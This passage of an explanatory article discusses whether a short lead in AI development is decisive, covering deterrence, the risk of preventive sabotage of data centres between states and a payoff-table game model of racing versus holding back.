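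A short lead is also easy to erase. If a leader is six months ahead and an attack stops its work for six months, the rival catches up. If the rival worked twice as fast, a three-month interruption would be enough.

Critics at RAND rejected the comparison with nuclear deterrence soon after the paper appeared. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for an attack that everyone would notice, whereas sabotage would respond to a training run, which looks much like ordinary business. A government would have to guess which run would matter, and might strike too early over a harmless project or too late to make any difference. Destroying a data centre also leaves the researchers, their methods and any copies of the model stored elsewhere. A project that expects attack can spread across many sites or move underground.

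If American nuclear weapons deter China from attacking the United States, they should also deter it from bombing American data centres, which leaves China mainly with hacking and deniable sabotage. And if China's own nuclear weapons would survive any AI-assisted attack, it has less reason to risk attacking at all. Weisiger concludes that preventive war over AI should be unlikely as long as leaders understand how limited the advantage would be. The danger is greatest when they overestimate it, and confident public claims that a lead of a few months would be decisive make that mistake more likely.

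### Whether a small lead is worth a race

*Against racing to AGI* uses the same doubts to argue that governments shouldn't race at all. It argues that being one step ahead isn't decisive, so for a decisive advantage a country might need to be at capability level 30 while its rival is at level 15. Theft, distillation and sabotage all make such a large lead hard to reach, and the gaps measured in 2026 are much closer to one or two steps than to 15. But the paper allows that a large lead could open up quickly if AI finds ever more efficient ways to train its successors and each discovery doesn't make the next one much harder.

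The paper models the choice between racing and holding back as a two-player game. If both hold back, each gets 3 points. If one races alone, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 2. Each player therefore does better by racing, whatever the other does. The paper then lowers the payoff for both racing from 2 to 1, because racing makes accidents, war and loss of control more likely. That alone doesn't change the best choice, since 1 is still better than 0.

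Suppose a lead of a few months is worth only 2.5 points to a government that races alone, because its rival soon catches up. If that government expects its rival to hold back, it now does better to hold back too and get 3 points. If it expects its rival to race, it will still want to race, unless falling a few months behind is also less harmful than it fears. The decision therefore depends on how long each side thinks a lead would last and whether it can see what the other is doing.
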